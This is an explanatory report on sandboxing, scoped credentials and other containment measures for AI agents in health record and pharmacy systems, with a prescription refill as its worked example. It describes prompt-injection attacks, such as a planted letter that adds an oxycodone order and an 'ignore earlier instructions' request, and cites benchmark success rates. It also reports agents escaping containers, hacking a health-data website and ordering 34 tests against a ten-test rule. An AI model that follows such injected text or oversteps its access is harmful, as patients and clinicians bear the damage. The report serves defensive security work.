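# Sandboxing and Least-Privilege Containment for AI Agents in Health Record and Pharmacy Systems

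## What an AI agent can reach in a hospital or pharmacy

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in several steps to complete a task. In health care, the tools are mostly systems that clinicians already use. The main one is the electronic health record (EHR), where a hospital or clinic keeps patients' charts and enters orders. Others handle prescriptions, scheduling and billing. An agent with such tools can read a chart, draft an order or renew a prescription. It can also do any of these wrongly if it misreads the task or is misled by text that somebody planted where it would look. Sandboxing and least-privilege containment limit the damage from such mistakes. They leave the model unchanged and restrict its surroundings: the computer it runs on, the network addresses it can contact, the records its login opens and the changes it can make.

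How much access there is to restrict depends on what an agent uses in its ordinary work. A prescription refill is a good example because it is routine and crosses from one organisation into another. In this invented case, a 61-year-old patient takes lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and has no refills left on the prescription.

### One refill, step by step

An AI agent opens a patient's chart through tool calls. A tool call is a short piece of structured text, produced by the model, that names a tool and its inputs, such as "fetch medications, patient 4417." Ordinary software around the model runs the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for outside tools and data sources. An MCP server gives the agent a list of tools, each with a description and the inputs it takes, and runs the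 calls on the systems behind it. Conventional software therefore always handles the model's request before it reaches the patient's record, and can check the request first.

The refill starts at the pharmacy, where pharmacists use a dispensing system to check prescriptions, print labels and track stock. When the system shows no refills left, the pharmacy sends a renewal request by e-prescribing, the electronic exchange of prescriptions and replies between prescribers and pharmacies. The request arrives in the doctor's inbox in the clinic's EHR, and the agent retrieves it there. The agent only reads data at this step, but it already needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that the EHR accepts as proof of identity.

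Next the agent reads the chart over FHIR, the standard format and interface that programs use to read and write health records. FHIR breaks a chart into small linked units called resources, such as a single lab value, diagnosis or prescription. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 2,931 clinical questions on de-identified hospital records, which contained about 9,000 resources per patient on average. A full record was about 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), more than the models could take in at once.

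The agent therefore has to request parts of the chart, and the tool's design determines how much each request returns. Lee and colleagues tried two designs. In the first, the agent writes its own query, in the form `Observation?patient=XXX&code=YYY&date=geZZZ`, which returns one kind of measurement for one patient since a given date. The second fetches every resource of a given type for a patient, so a call meant to find the latest potassium value returns all the patient's observations. For the refill, the agent needs the current prescriptions, allergies, recent blood pressures, and potassium and kidney results. Both tools can retrieve these, but the second exposes far more of the chart than the task requires. The first is more precise, but the agent can use it just as easily on any other patient's chart unless software outside the model fixes the patient number. All the returned data is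 protected health information (PHI), meaning health data that can be tied to a person and is covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law. This step uses a token for the FHIR interface and only reads data.

The third step is the interaction check. The patient also takes spironolactone, which can push potassium too high when combined with lisinopril, so the agent looks up the pair in a drug database and compares the warning with the last lab result. Some clinics have such a database inside the EHR. Others use an outside service with its own key, so the agent sends data out even though it is only looking something up. The lookup requires the drug list but not the patient's name or date of birth, which a badly built tool may send anyway.

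Once the agent has a normal potassium result, it drafts the renewal with the drug, dose, quantity and number of refills. This is its first write, and it needs a credential that can create orders in the EHR. While the order is a draft, a clinician can still discard it. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle in Health Systems* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same division between drafting and approval for a hospital discharge assistant, which prepares medication changes that a clinician must approve before the medication list is updated.

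The second write is sending the renewal to the pharmacy. The EHR's e-prescribing module transmits it under the prescriber's name and authority to the pharmacy's dispensing system, where a pharmacist reviews and fills it. The agent's output therefore reaches the pharmacy even though the agent has no login there. The clinic can send a cancellation or telephone the pharmacy until the patient collects the drug, but after that no software can undo the step.

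### Whose login the agent uses

An agent commonly uses either a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, or a clinician's delegated identity. Delegated identity is convenient because the doctor's role already covers everything a refill involves. But a doctor's login may also open every chart in the clinic and order nearly any drug in the catalogue, while a refill needs only one chart, a few data types and one order.

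Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task lasts. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), writing that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The first benefit they named was that it limits the damage from an accident or error.

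Under the rule, the refill agent would get a token that expires within minutes and lets it read only this patient's medications, allergies and relevant results and draft one renewal. FHIR systems can express such limits with SMART scopes, and HIPAA's minimum necessary standard also supports limiting access for many uses of PHI.

Time limits on access are easy to forget. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an AI note-taker that joined an online meeting of liver specialists at an Ontario hospital in September 2024. Nobody in the meeting had invited it. It joined through the calendar of a physician who had left fifteen months earlier but was still on the recurring invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the result to 65 people, twelve of whom no longer worked there. There was no break-in, and every account and invitation worked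 as designed, although the reason for the access had ended long before.

### How text turns into instructions

Access that an agent doesn't need is riskier because the agent may follow instructions from people it doesn't work for. In prompt injection, an attacker places text where an agent will read it, to get the agent to follow it as an instruction. Goh and colleagues distinguish two forms. In direct injection, the attacker types the instruction to the model, for instance telling it to ignore its earlier instructions and list all patients with HIV. In indirect injection, the attacker hides the instruction in material the model will fetch later, such as a web page, an email or a clinical note imported from elsewhere.

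The refill agent reads plenty of such material, which may include free-text comments in the pharmacy's request, scanned letters from other hospitals, and messages patients send through the clinic's website. Suppose one imported letter contains a line telling any software that processes the chart to add a month of oxycodone to the next renewal. The model receives that line in the same stream of text as the clinic's own instructions, and nothing in the format forces it to treat the instructions as commands and the line as data. How often a model follows such a line varies with the model and its defences. When it does, it acts through a valid login and a permitted tool, and the resulting order looks like any other from that doctor in the EHR. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, reports that security specialists worry an outsider could take over an agent working under a physician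 and use it to look up sensitive data and move across clinical systems.

Limiting what the login may do or checking the particular action can stop this, but checking the login cannot, because the login is genuine.

### What US law already requires

HIPAA's Security Rule sets technical safeguards for electronic PHI. The text, in the 2019 edition of the Department of Health and Human Services' *Technical safeguards*, dates from 2003, with amendments in 2013, many years before language-model agents. For access control, an organisation must admit only "those persons or software programs" to which it has granted access rights, give each user a unique identifier and have a procedure for emergencies. It must also record and examine activity in systems that contain PHI, and guard data sent over a network against unauthorised access, with encryption where it deems that appropriate. The phrase "software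 programs" brings AI agents within the rule, but the section does not specify how narrow a program's rights must be. If an agent works under a doctor's identifier, the log may not show which of the two acted. The department proposed a stricter rule in January 2025 but has since taken the final version off its current agenda. *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), from the EHR Association, a trade group of record-system vendors, gives July 2027 as the earliest date for it.

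### How far deployment has gone

The fullest recent figures come from Imprivata, which has an interest in them because it sells access-control products to hospitals, including one for managing the identities of AI agents. It hired the research firm Vanson Bourne to survey 250 US health leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy, and released the results in September 2026. According to TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026), 28% said their organisation had deployed agents, 44% said it was running pilots or proofs of concept, and another 21% said it expected to deploy agents within a year.

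Respondents also said agents were involved in 33% of clinical workflows and 37% of operational ones (Pennic, 2026, *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI*). These figures look high. If the clinical figure is an average over all 250 organisations, those with agents live or on trial would have them in nearly half of their clinical workflows. The figures are executives' estimates, and "involved" may include very minor uses.

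The most widely repeated figure was 72%, the share of respondents who said, in Pennic's account, that AI tools or agents are deployed without formal IT approval "at least occasionally". Bettelheim omits that qualifier, which makes the finding sound like a standing practice. A hospital where one department once adopted a transcription tool without asking would count towards the 72%. Brinsa points out that the figure is not the share of deployments that lack approval, that it covers tools that are not agents, and that it does not measure incidents. Brinsa adds that the methodology page omits the fieldwork dates, the response rate and the questionnaire, so outsiders cannot check the question itself.

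Still, occasionally skipping the approval process seems to be common. *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another survey, in which 70% of 151 leaders had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without the IT department's knowledge. That question covered software made with AI, which need not be an agent, so the two percentages do not measure the same thing.

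Imprivata's questions about credentials are less quoted but more useful for containment. Brinsa reports that 35% of the organisations run agents in clinical workflows under delegated clinician identity, 46% mix delegated identity with service accounts, and only 16% rely on service accounts alone. In about four out of five organisations, at least some agents therefore use a login designed for a person. A service account separates the agent's actions from the clinician's in the log, but an administrator can still give it too much access. Respondents' answers about control are hard to reconcile: 86% were fairly confident that they could fully control what agents do, but only 17% thought that existing identity systems would suffice without adaptation.

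Technical limits don't help with an agent the IT department doesn't know about. The main measures for known agents are as follows, with the refill as the example.

| Measure | What it restricts | In the refill task |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The files, processes and devices the agent's program can reach | Other programs' files on the clinic's server stay closed |
| Ephemeral compute | How long the working environment lasts | Working copies of the chart vanish when the task ends |
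| Egress allowlist | Network destinations | The agent can contact the EHR and the drug database only |
| Scoped credential | The data, actions and time a token covers | One patient, one draft renewal, a few minutes |
| Credential proxy | Who holds the secrets | The EHR token never enters the text the model reads |
| Minimum necessary access, with break-glass override | How much of the chart opens without an emergency | Medications and relevant results open; unrelated notes do not |
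| Separation of tenants and patients | Paths between different organisations' or patients' data | Another clinic's records stay out of reach |
| Pre-execution gate | Which tool calls run | The oxycodone order stops before it reaches the EHR |
| Caps on changes | The number and kind of changes to orders | Same drug, same dose; anything else goes to a clinician |

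## Compromise and the size of the damage

A compromised agent is one that acts against the interests of the people it serves, whatever the cause. An unwanted oxycodone order looks the same at the pharmacy whether an outsider planted the instruction, a thief used the clinic's token, or the model misread a letter. The cause still matters for prevention, because some routes are much easier for an attacker than others, and a misreading by the model involves no attacker.

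### Four routes to compromise

Injecting text is the easiest attack, because the attacker only has to get words into something the agent will read. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) attacked a program that drafts medical reports. The paper assumes one attacker who can write in the free-text fields of a patient's visit record and another who can add entries to the reference library that the program searches for similar cases. Neither needs access to the model or to the server that runs the program.

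A manipulative user talks to the agent directly. This could be a patient using a pharmacy's chat window to seek an early refill, or a clerk curious about a neighbour's chart. Besides direct injection, users can try jailbreaking, which Goh and colleagues class separately and which uses role play, hypothetical questions or unusual phrasing to get around the model's safeguards. The user's gain depends on whose access the agent has. An agent with only the clerk's rights can't give the clerk anything they couldn't already access, while an agent on a broad service account may hand over whatever that account can access.

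Attackers can also bypass the model. Someone who steals the agent's token can query the EHR directly, however well the model resists injected text. An attacker can also tamper with a tool so that its code does something other than what the agent sensibly requested. Kearns's redesigned program accepted only tools on a fixed list, which would stop a hostile MCP server from adding new ones but would not detect a change in the description or behaviour of a tool already on the list.

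Finally, an agent can overreach without being attacked, and then a filter that searches for malicious text has nothing to find. The uninvited note-taker that Brinsa describes exposed seven patients' details this way. KFF's *What Should Health Care Do About AI’s Lack of Guardrails?* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent also did so in 2026, when it hacked into an Australian government website containing health data.

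### How often attacks succeed

The simplest tests give the model no tools and assess only its advice. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, staged 216 conversations between a scripted patient and three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. In half of the conversations, a program added hidden instructions to the patient's message on its way to the model, sometimes supported by invented studies. The models recommended the unsafe treatment in 102 of these 108 conversations, compared with 4 of the 108 without hidden instructions. Two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, the unsafe advice persisted in 75 of the 108 conversations with hidden instructions.

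The team also tested the leading models of October 2025 on one scenario, thalidomide for a pregnant woman. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. Fifteen runs of one scenario show that strong models could fail this badly, but they are too few to estimate how often. Newer models have since replaced all six models tested.

*MPIB* (Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark; Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) is much larger, with 9,697 cases built from medical exam questions and questions about research papers. Most are harmless or borderline questions included for comparison. Another 644 contain a direct injection, and 582 contain an indirect one, placed in a document given to the model as reference material. An AI judge scored each answer for clinical harm from 0 to 4, with 3 and above counted as severe.

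Without any defence, the 13 models gave severely harmful answers to between 64% and 99% of the direct attacks and between 2% and 64% of the indirect ones. Including moderate harm raises the indirect range to between 53% and 92%, so a poisoned document often made an answer worse without making it severely harmful. Extra medical training did not protect the models. For each kind of attack, the four models with the highest rates of severe harm had all received such training.

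These percentages have several limitations. More than a quarter of the judge's verdicts on attack cases were unreadable, and the headline figures count those as unsafe, which pushes the rates up. The number of verdicts implies only 131 attack cases per model for each defence setting. The benchmark always gives the model the poisoned document, so the results don't account for the chance that an attacker fails to get it there. Newer models have also superseded all 13 tested, which come from families such as Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Meditron.

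Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, reran the 582 indirect cases on a more recent model, Qwen3.8-27B. It gave moderately or severely harmful answers to 28.9% of them, compared with 53% or more for the older models. The judge model was also different, so the drop is only rough evidence of progress. They also tested systems in which several agents discuss a case before deciding, which is meant to help them catch each other's mistakes. In exam questions with one injected passage, the attacker's chosen answer replaced a correct one in up to 61% of cases. Discussion didn't reliably help, because every agent read the same poisoned record.

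All of these tests assess only text responses. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, gave agents tools and measured how the agents used them. The platform simulates more than 50 services, including a hospital with 22 tools for records, test results, prescriptions and billing. The agents' ordinary work was to diagnose patients, plan treatment and prepare bills. Each attack was designed to cause one of eight harms, such as a false diagnosis, a drug the patient is allergic to or an inflated bill. Software then checked the simulated systems to determine whether the harm had occurred, which is stronger evidence than an AI judge's opinion of an answer.

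The platform's indirect attacks arrive through a tool description, an add-on or stored data. Each row below pairs a model with the agent framework that ran it, which is the software that passes on the model's tool calls.

| Model and framework | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Direct attacks that succeeded | Ordinary medical tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, OpenAI Agents SDK | 47.2% | 71.1% | 66.3% |
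| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 37.5% | 60.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenClaw | 48.2% | 43.1% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.5, OpenClaw | 19.1% | 30.4% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 51.7% | 75.1% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 16.6% | 54.7% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google ADK | 49.1% | 62.7% | 81.9% |

In the same framework, GPT-5.4's success rates for direct and indirect attacks were both about ten points lower than GPT-5.2's, and its task completion rate was twenty points higher. GPT-5.5 did better still, but in a different framework. The framework can matter as much as the model. Moving GPT-5.2 to OpenClaw cut the success rate of direct attacks from 71.1% to 43.1% but barely changed the rate for indirect attacks. Newer releases have superseded every model in the table.

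Chen and colleagues kept only attacks that had already worked on GPT-5.1. This raises the rates by excluding weak attempts, and the attacks may work best on that model's close relatives. But nobody adapted the attacks to the other models, as a determined attacker would, which lowers the rates for those models.

The averages also combine very different rates for different harms. Models are much better at resisting requests that look like privacy violations than requests for orders that a reasonable doctor might have placed. Under indirect attack, GPT-5.4 ordered an unnecessary expensive test in 84.6% of the relevant cases and an unnecessarily expensive drug in 86.2%. It ignored an allergy in 10% and never collected personal data it didn't need. In one case, someone had added a made-up hospital policy to the description of a test-ordering tool. The agent correctly diagnosed a patient's haemorrhoids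 but still ordered a colonoscopy and a pelvic MRI, although a simpler examination had already shown the cause.

### Blast radius

Success rates describe how easily an agent goes wrong. The harm that follows depends on what the agent can reach and how long it runs. Its blast radius is the most damage it can do before someone stops it, counted in records exposed and actions taken. For records, the upper limit is

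records exposed ≤ min(*N*, *r* × *T*)

where *N* is the number of records the agent's access opens, *r* is the number it can read per minute, and *T* is the number of minutes until someone stops it.

In a hypothetical hospital group with 500,000 patient records, an agent's service account can open all of them. At 60 reads a minute, one record each, the agent can read 60 × 480 = 28,800 records in an eight-hour session, about 6% of the total. But if the same account can also run a bulk export, a request that returns the data of a whole patient population, one call can extract all 500,000 records, and a limit on calls per minute won't prevent it.

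| Situation | Read rate × time | Most records exposed |
|---|---|---|
| One eight-hour session | 28,800 | 28,800 |
| Unnoticed from Friday 5 p.m. to Monday 9 a.m. | 230,400 | 230,400 |
| Unnoticed for a week | 604,800 | 500,000 |
| One permitted bulk export | Does not apply | 500,000 |

The formula shows which control is worth tightening. For the session and the weekend, slower reading or faster detection lowers the total, but cutting the account's reach from 500,000 records to 300,000 would not. Once a bulk export is available, only the account's reach affects the total.

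The result is an upper limit. Actual exposure may be lower because an attacker still needs a way to get the records the agent has read out of the system. The count also treats all records alike, although leaking one psychiatric history may do more harm than leaking a thousand lists of vaccination dates.

Changes to records need a count of their own. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of agents on a simulated EHR, the agents can create medication orders, requests for tests and referrals, appointments and messages to patients. For each type of action,

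actions taken ≤ min(*A*, *w* × *T*)

where *A* is the number of such actions that the surrounding systems will accept and *w* is the number the agent can take per minute. If nothing caps the number, an agent that sends five prescription renewals a minute can send 2,400 in an eight-hour session.

The clinic can still cancel many of those renewals, so the formula needs a term for undoing. Let *d* be the undo window, the time after an action during which someone can still reverse it. Actions from the last *d* minutes before the agent stops are recoverable, and the rest are not:

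actions past undoing ≤ min(*A*, *w* × max(0, *T* − *d*))

Suppose an agent sends 5 renewals a minute during a 480-minute session, patients can collect each drug two hours after the clinic sends the renewal, and the clinic cancels everything as soon as it stops the agent. Patients may already have collected the drugs for up to 5 × (480 − 120) = 1,800 renewals. If the agent can only write drafts that wait overnight for a doctor, the undo window (the time in which the clinic can still cancel) is longer than the session, and no drugs will have been collected. For a record sent to an outsider, the undo window is zero minutes because nobody can retrieve the information.

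These totals don't measure how severe each action is. One wrong dose can kill a patient, while a thousand duplicate appointments give front-desk staff a difficult week. A hospital therefore has to set the limits separately for each type of action.

### The argument for limits outside the model

The case for containment has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Text from outsiders can mislead a model that reads it.
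2. Limits that other software enforces hold whatever the model decides.
3. The damage from a misled agent therefore stays within those limits.

The evidence for the claim about misleading text is strong, because the claim requires only that models can fail, and every model in the tests above failed at least some of the time. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee. That limit remains even if failure rates are falling and the next generation of models brings them close to zero. A guard that is right 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and attackers can look for those failures by trying repeatedly. If each poisoned letter has a 1% chance of success and the chances are independent, an attacker who sends a hundred letters has a 63% chance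 of at least one success.

Developers may also be unable to train the weakness away completely, because an agent has to take some direction from what it reads. It learns how to use a tool from the tool's documentation, and a pharmacy's note that the patient wants a 90-day supply is a legitimate reason to change a draft. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that injection exploits this same ability, so the difficulty is separating acceptable instructions from harmful ones. The tests don't measure how often hospitals will face attacks, because they start with the hostile text already in place.

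The claim that outside limits hold is weaker, because it depends on whether hospitals can build limits that work. Such a limit must first be outside the model. In one of Chen and colleagues' direct attacks, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to order fewer than ten tests per patient, even if the task called for more. A user presented the session as a training exercise, and the agent ordered 34. The rule was only text for the model to weigh. A counter in the ordering software would have refused the tenth test whether or not the model believed the user.

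The right limit on an agent's access is also hard to set in advance. An ordinary phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs beforehand. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that because an agent gets its task in a sentence, the right permissions are unknown until the task arrives and may change with the next request. "Renew this patient's lisinopril" translates easily into access to one chart, a few data types and one order. "Sort out her medicines before discharge" is harder to translate, so a cautious administrator will either block useful work or grant more access than the task needs.

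The limit must also apply at a point where the action's meaning is clear. Some agents operate ordinary screens through clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks can't distinguish signing a prescription from closing a window, so the check has to happen later, when the software sends a recognisable request to the EHR. Every route to the EHR has to pass through that check, because an agent with a second, forgotten login can bypass it.

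The limits can be very effective when these conditions are met. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action. In one of the paper's designs, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything from outside. A refill agent built this way would commit to reading the request and the chart, checking interactions and drafting a lisinopril renewal. The imported letter could not add an oxycodone order, because no step in the plan creates one.

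### When the permitted action is the harm

The conclusion follows if both premises hold, but an action within the agent's limits can still be harmful, which is the most serious objection to relying on containment. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own design. In their example, an assistant has committed to emailing the day's schedule to the user's boss. Hostile text in the calendar cannot change the recipient or add a second email, but it can rewrite the message.

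The clinical version is worse. Suppose the refill patient's potassium has risen to a dangerous level, and an imported note contains a claim that a specialist has reviewed the result and wants lisinopril continued. The agent renews the drug, having read one chart, contacted only approved addresses and drafted the one order its token covers. The drug and dose match the existing prescription, but the patient should not take lisinopril with potassium that high.

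Kearns measured how much harm agents can still do when their access is limited. The report-drafting program originally gave one agent broad access to tools and data. Kearns rebuilt it so that each agent had only the tools and data for its part of the work, then ran attacks against both versions with five small or mid-sized models. The success rate of attacks aimed at goals outside the task, such as extracting data or misusing tools, fell from 21.7% to 2.5%, and the rebuilt version disclosed no patient record. But 35 attacks on the rebuilt version succeeded, and 32 of those changed the reported Covid-19 diagnosis. Restricting access could not have prevented those changes, because the program's job was to write a diagnosis.

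Kearns grouped the attacks by goal only after seeing the results, and the redesign changed many things at once, so the exact split may not be reliable. The pattern still fits the DecodingTrust-Agent results, in which the most successful attacks produced orders that each looked defensible. Containment protects well against theft of records and misuse of tools, but poorly against wrong answers to the questions the agent is supposed to answer.

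That weakness is the main reason to make models harder to mislead as well. Sakib and colleagues found that a model that had followed an injected passage rejected it in 84% to 89% of cases when asked separately whether the patient's findings supported it. They used this to build a defence that needs no retraining and separates findings, such as symptoms and test results, from judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations. A second model checks each judgement against the findings, and the system decides again without the judgements that fail. On exam questions, the defence cut the attack success rate from 22–61%, depending on the system, to 4–7%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

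Attackers who could see the answer and rewrite their text up to five times still succeeded against the defence in 27% to 35% of cases. The defence also assumes the findings are true, so it would probably catch the false note about the specialist but not a forged potassium result. Exam questions are much tidier than real charts, where the relevant finding may be missing or years old.

Robustness lowers the chance of compromise, and containment limits the damage that follows. Expected damage is the product of the two, so a tenfold cut in each gives a hundredfold cut overall, provided they are independent. For stolen records, containment can provide most of the reduction, since an agent that can open only one chart cannot leak half a million. In the lisinopril renewal, the damage is already limited to one order for one patient, and access limits cannot reduce it further without stopping the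 agent from doing its job. The remaining options are to make the error less likely or to have something other than the agent check the potassium result before the order goes out.

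## Isolated and short-lived computing environments

The refill agent has so far only called tools, but many agents also write and run programs. Suppose the doctor wants to know, before renewing the lisinopril, whether the patient's potassium has been rising over the past five years. The agent saves the test results in `labs.csv`, writes a short Python script to fit a trend line, and runs it on the clinic's server without anyone reading it first. If an instruction planted in an imported letter has misled the model, the script might also search the server for other patients' files or saved passwords.

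A sandbox is a computing environment that restricts which files, processes and devices the program inside can reach. Programs get access to the disk, memory and network by making system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A system call is a request to open a file, for instance, or to start another program. The kernel carries out the request if the program's user account has permission. Without a sandbox, a script that an agent runs uses the agent's account and can open every file that account can open.

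Containers, gVisor and microVMs are common sandboxes for agents. They differ mainly in which kernel handles the script's system calls.

### One command in three sandboxes

An ordinary container, such as one made with Docker, shares the server's kernel but limits which parts of the machine are visible to the script. When the agent runs the script, Docker has the kernel set up namespaces, which give the container its own lists of files, processes and network connections. The script's call to open `labs.csv` goes straight to the server's kernel, which finds the file among the container's files and returns the contents. If the script looks for another patient's folder, the kernel finds nothing by that name. The kernel also uses control groups to cap how much of the machine the container can use. A sample configuration in Anthropic's developer guide, *Securely deploying AI agents*, allows 2 GB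 of memory, two processors and 100 processes. A script that keeps copying itself soon reaches the process limit, and the rest of the server keeps running.

All containers on a server share its kernel. To escape a container, an attacker who controls the script must exploit either a setup mistake, such as a sensitive folder left attached to the container, or a flaw in the kernel, which is a very large program. *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) reports that container escapes usually involve a kernel flaw. Moore and Zenla work for Edera, which sells a competing product, but Anthropic also warns about the shared kernel.

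gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the script and the server. This second kernel, called the Sentry, runs in user space, meaning that it is an ordinary program without the real kernel's powers. gVisor intercepts the script's call to open `labs.csv`, and the Sentry handles it. The Sentry has no right to open files itself, so it gets the file through a separate helper process called the Gofer. The Gofer can reach files but not the network, according to the project's blog, gVisor (2019). Many other calls, such as those that start a new process, end in the Sentry. Reading and writing still involve the server's kernel, but the Sentry makes its own request and never passes the script's call through.

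An attacker therefore has to take over the Sentry first. This gives them control of a process with very few rights, and they still need a flaw in the server's kernel that they can trigger through the limited set of system calls the Sentry can make.

A microVM is a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. Firecracker, a widely used program for running microVMs, provides only a few virtual devices so that the machine starts quickly and leaves little to attack. When the script tries to open `labs.csv` in a Firecracker microVM, the call goes to the microVM's own kernel, called the guest kernel. The guest kernel looks for the file on a virtual disk, and Firecracker, running on the server, fetches the data from real storage. The processor's virtualisation features keep the guest's memory separate from the server's.

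An attacker who compromises the guest kernel controls only the virtual machine. To reach the server, the attacker needs another flaw, either in Firecracker's virtual devices or in the hypervisor, the software that divides the real machine among virtual ones. Firecracker's hypervisor is part of the Linux kernel, so Moore and Zenla still count the server's kernel among the parts that must be secure, even though the script cannot call it directly.

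Anthropic rates the isolation of both gVisor and virtual machines as "excellent" when set up correctly, but cautions that a virtual machine isn't automatically safer than gVisor. It says a container's isolation depends on its configuration. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a sandbox lighter than a container for developers' own computers, but still recommends a microVM where several customers share a machine and some may be hostile. Any choice may need to be revisited, because researchers have found exploitable flaws in containers, gVisor and virtual machines. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites cases of AI agents escaping from containers and virtual machines.

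### What isolation costs

The only figures from a health company come from *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026), which describes the security design for a fleet of nine agents. Maiti reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection. Model inference takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds per step, so a new connection adds at most 1% to that time. Sequential file reads take 20 to 40% longer, but Maiti argues that this hardly affects response times because those reads don't delay inference.

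Maiti doesn't say how these figures were obtained. The paper also lists gVisor as part of the architecture the company was still moving to, so the figures may come from a trial rather than daily operation.

Independent measurements support the general point. *Nanvix* (2026) proposes a new operating system for short-lived cloud programs and compares it with existing sandboxes on one Intel server. The test program was a tiny web service that returns whatever it receives. A cold start is the time from sending a request to getting the reply when nothing is running yet.

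| Environment | Kernel that handles the program's system calls | Median cold start | Median network round trip once running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain process, no sandbox | The server's | 3 ms | 0.12 ms |
| gVisor | The Sentry | 161 ms | 0.39 ms |
| Firecracker, started from scratch | Its own guest kernel | 1,055 ms | 0.24 ms |
| Firecracker, restored from a saved snapshot | Its own guest kernel | 69 ms | Not reported separately |

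Once running, gVisor added about a quarter of a millisecond per round trip. Maiti instead reports the delay in opening a connection, which takes more steps than using one. Both delays are tiny compared with the model's inference time.

Anthropic says Firecracker can boot in under 125 milliseconds, about an eighth of the time in the table. The table's figure also includes setting up the network, starting the program and returning the first reply, so it is closer to the delay a waiting clinician would notice. The table leaves out ordinary containers. Moore and Zenla measured 381 milliseconds to start one with Docker. In Wang and Zheng's test, Docker took about 44 times as long as their own sandbox, or roughly a quarter of a second. Each team used a different machine, so these numbers can't be used to rank Docker against the sandboxes in the table.

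gVisor can badly slow programs that make many system calls. Engineers at the payments company Ant, writing on gVisor's blog (2021), put the overhead of intercepting one system call at about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for a native call. A program that mostly calculates makes few calls and barely slows, but one that constantly opens and closes files can run 10 to 200 times slower, by Anthropic's estimate. The potassium script opens one data file and would finish in about the same time. An agent that sorts ten thousand scanned letters into folders might take longer, so the clinic should time that job before choosing gVisor for it.

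Startup becomes the larger overhead when every tool call gets a fresh environment. With 20 calls, starting Firecracker from scratch each time would add about 21 seconds to a task, while restoring snapshots would add about 1.4 seconds. Startup takes even longer when software is missing. In *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026), a container whose software packages were not yet on the machine took 17.4 seconds to be ready, 15 of them spent downloading and unpacking the packages. Restoring a snapshot with a package already loaded took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

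Operators can't always prepare the right packages in advance either, because an agent decides what it needs as it goes. In 31% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent loaded new packages after its first step. *SpecBox* (2026) proposes guessing which environment the agent will need next and starting it while the model is still writing. These delays give operators a reason to keep environments running between tasks, which undermines the other protection, a short life.

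### Short life as a separate protection

Ephemeral compute is a computing environment that an operator creates for one task or session and destroys afterwards. It limits how long a program and its working files exist, whereas isolation limits what the program can reach while it runs. People often mention the two together, and one product may provide both.

A computing environment can be isolated without being short-lived, and the reverse. Suppose the refill agent works in a well-isolated microVM that the clinic never restarts. At 40 refills a day, the machine may hold 2,400 downloaded extracts from patients' charts after 60 working days, and an attacker who takes control of it then gets them all. If the clinic instead destroys the machine after each refill, the attacker gets one extract. If the agent works in a container that lasts 30 seconds but has the clinic's shared drive attached, no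 extracts build up inside the container, but the script can read anything on the drive while it runs.

*Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) gives an example that combines the two. A customer-support agent writes a script to calculate a refund. The surrounding software saves the script in a temporary folder, mounts it read-only in a new gVisor container, and runs it with no network connection, 64 MB of memory and a tenth of a processor. It limits the run to five seconds and sets Docker to delete the container once the script ends. The potassium script would fit these restrictions with small changes, since it needs one more input file and no network access.

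Deleting the environment after a short time also removes anything an attacker has installed in it, such as a program that a misled agent left running in the background. But the original letter, with its planted line, is still in the chart. The next session that opens the chart will read the same line, so starting with a clean environment doesn't make another compromise less likely.

### What survives when the environment is gone

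Destroying an environment deletes its memory and its own disk, but the agent's software saves a lot of data elsewhere, and that data remains.

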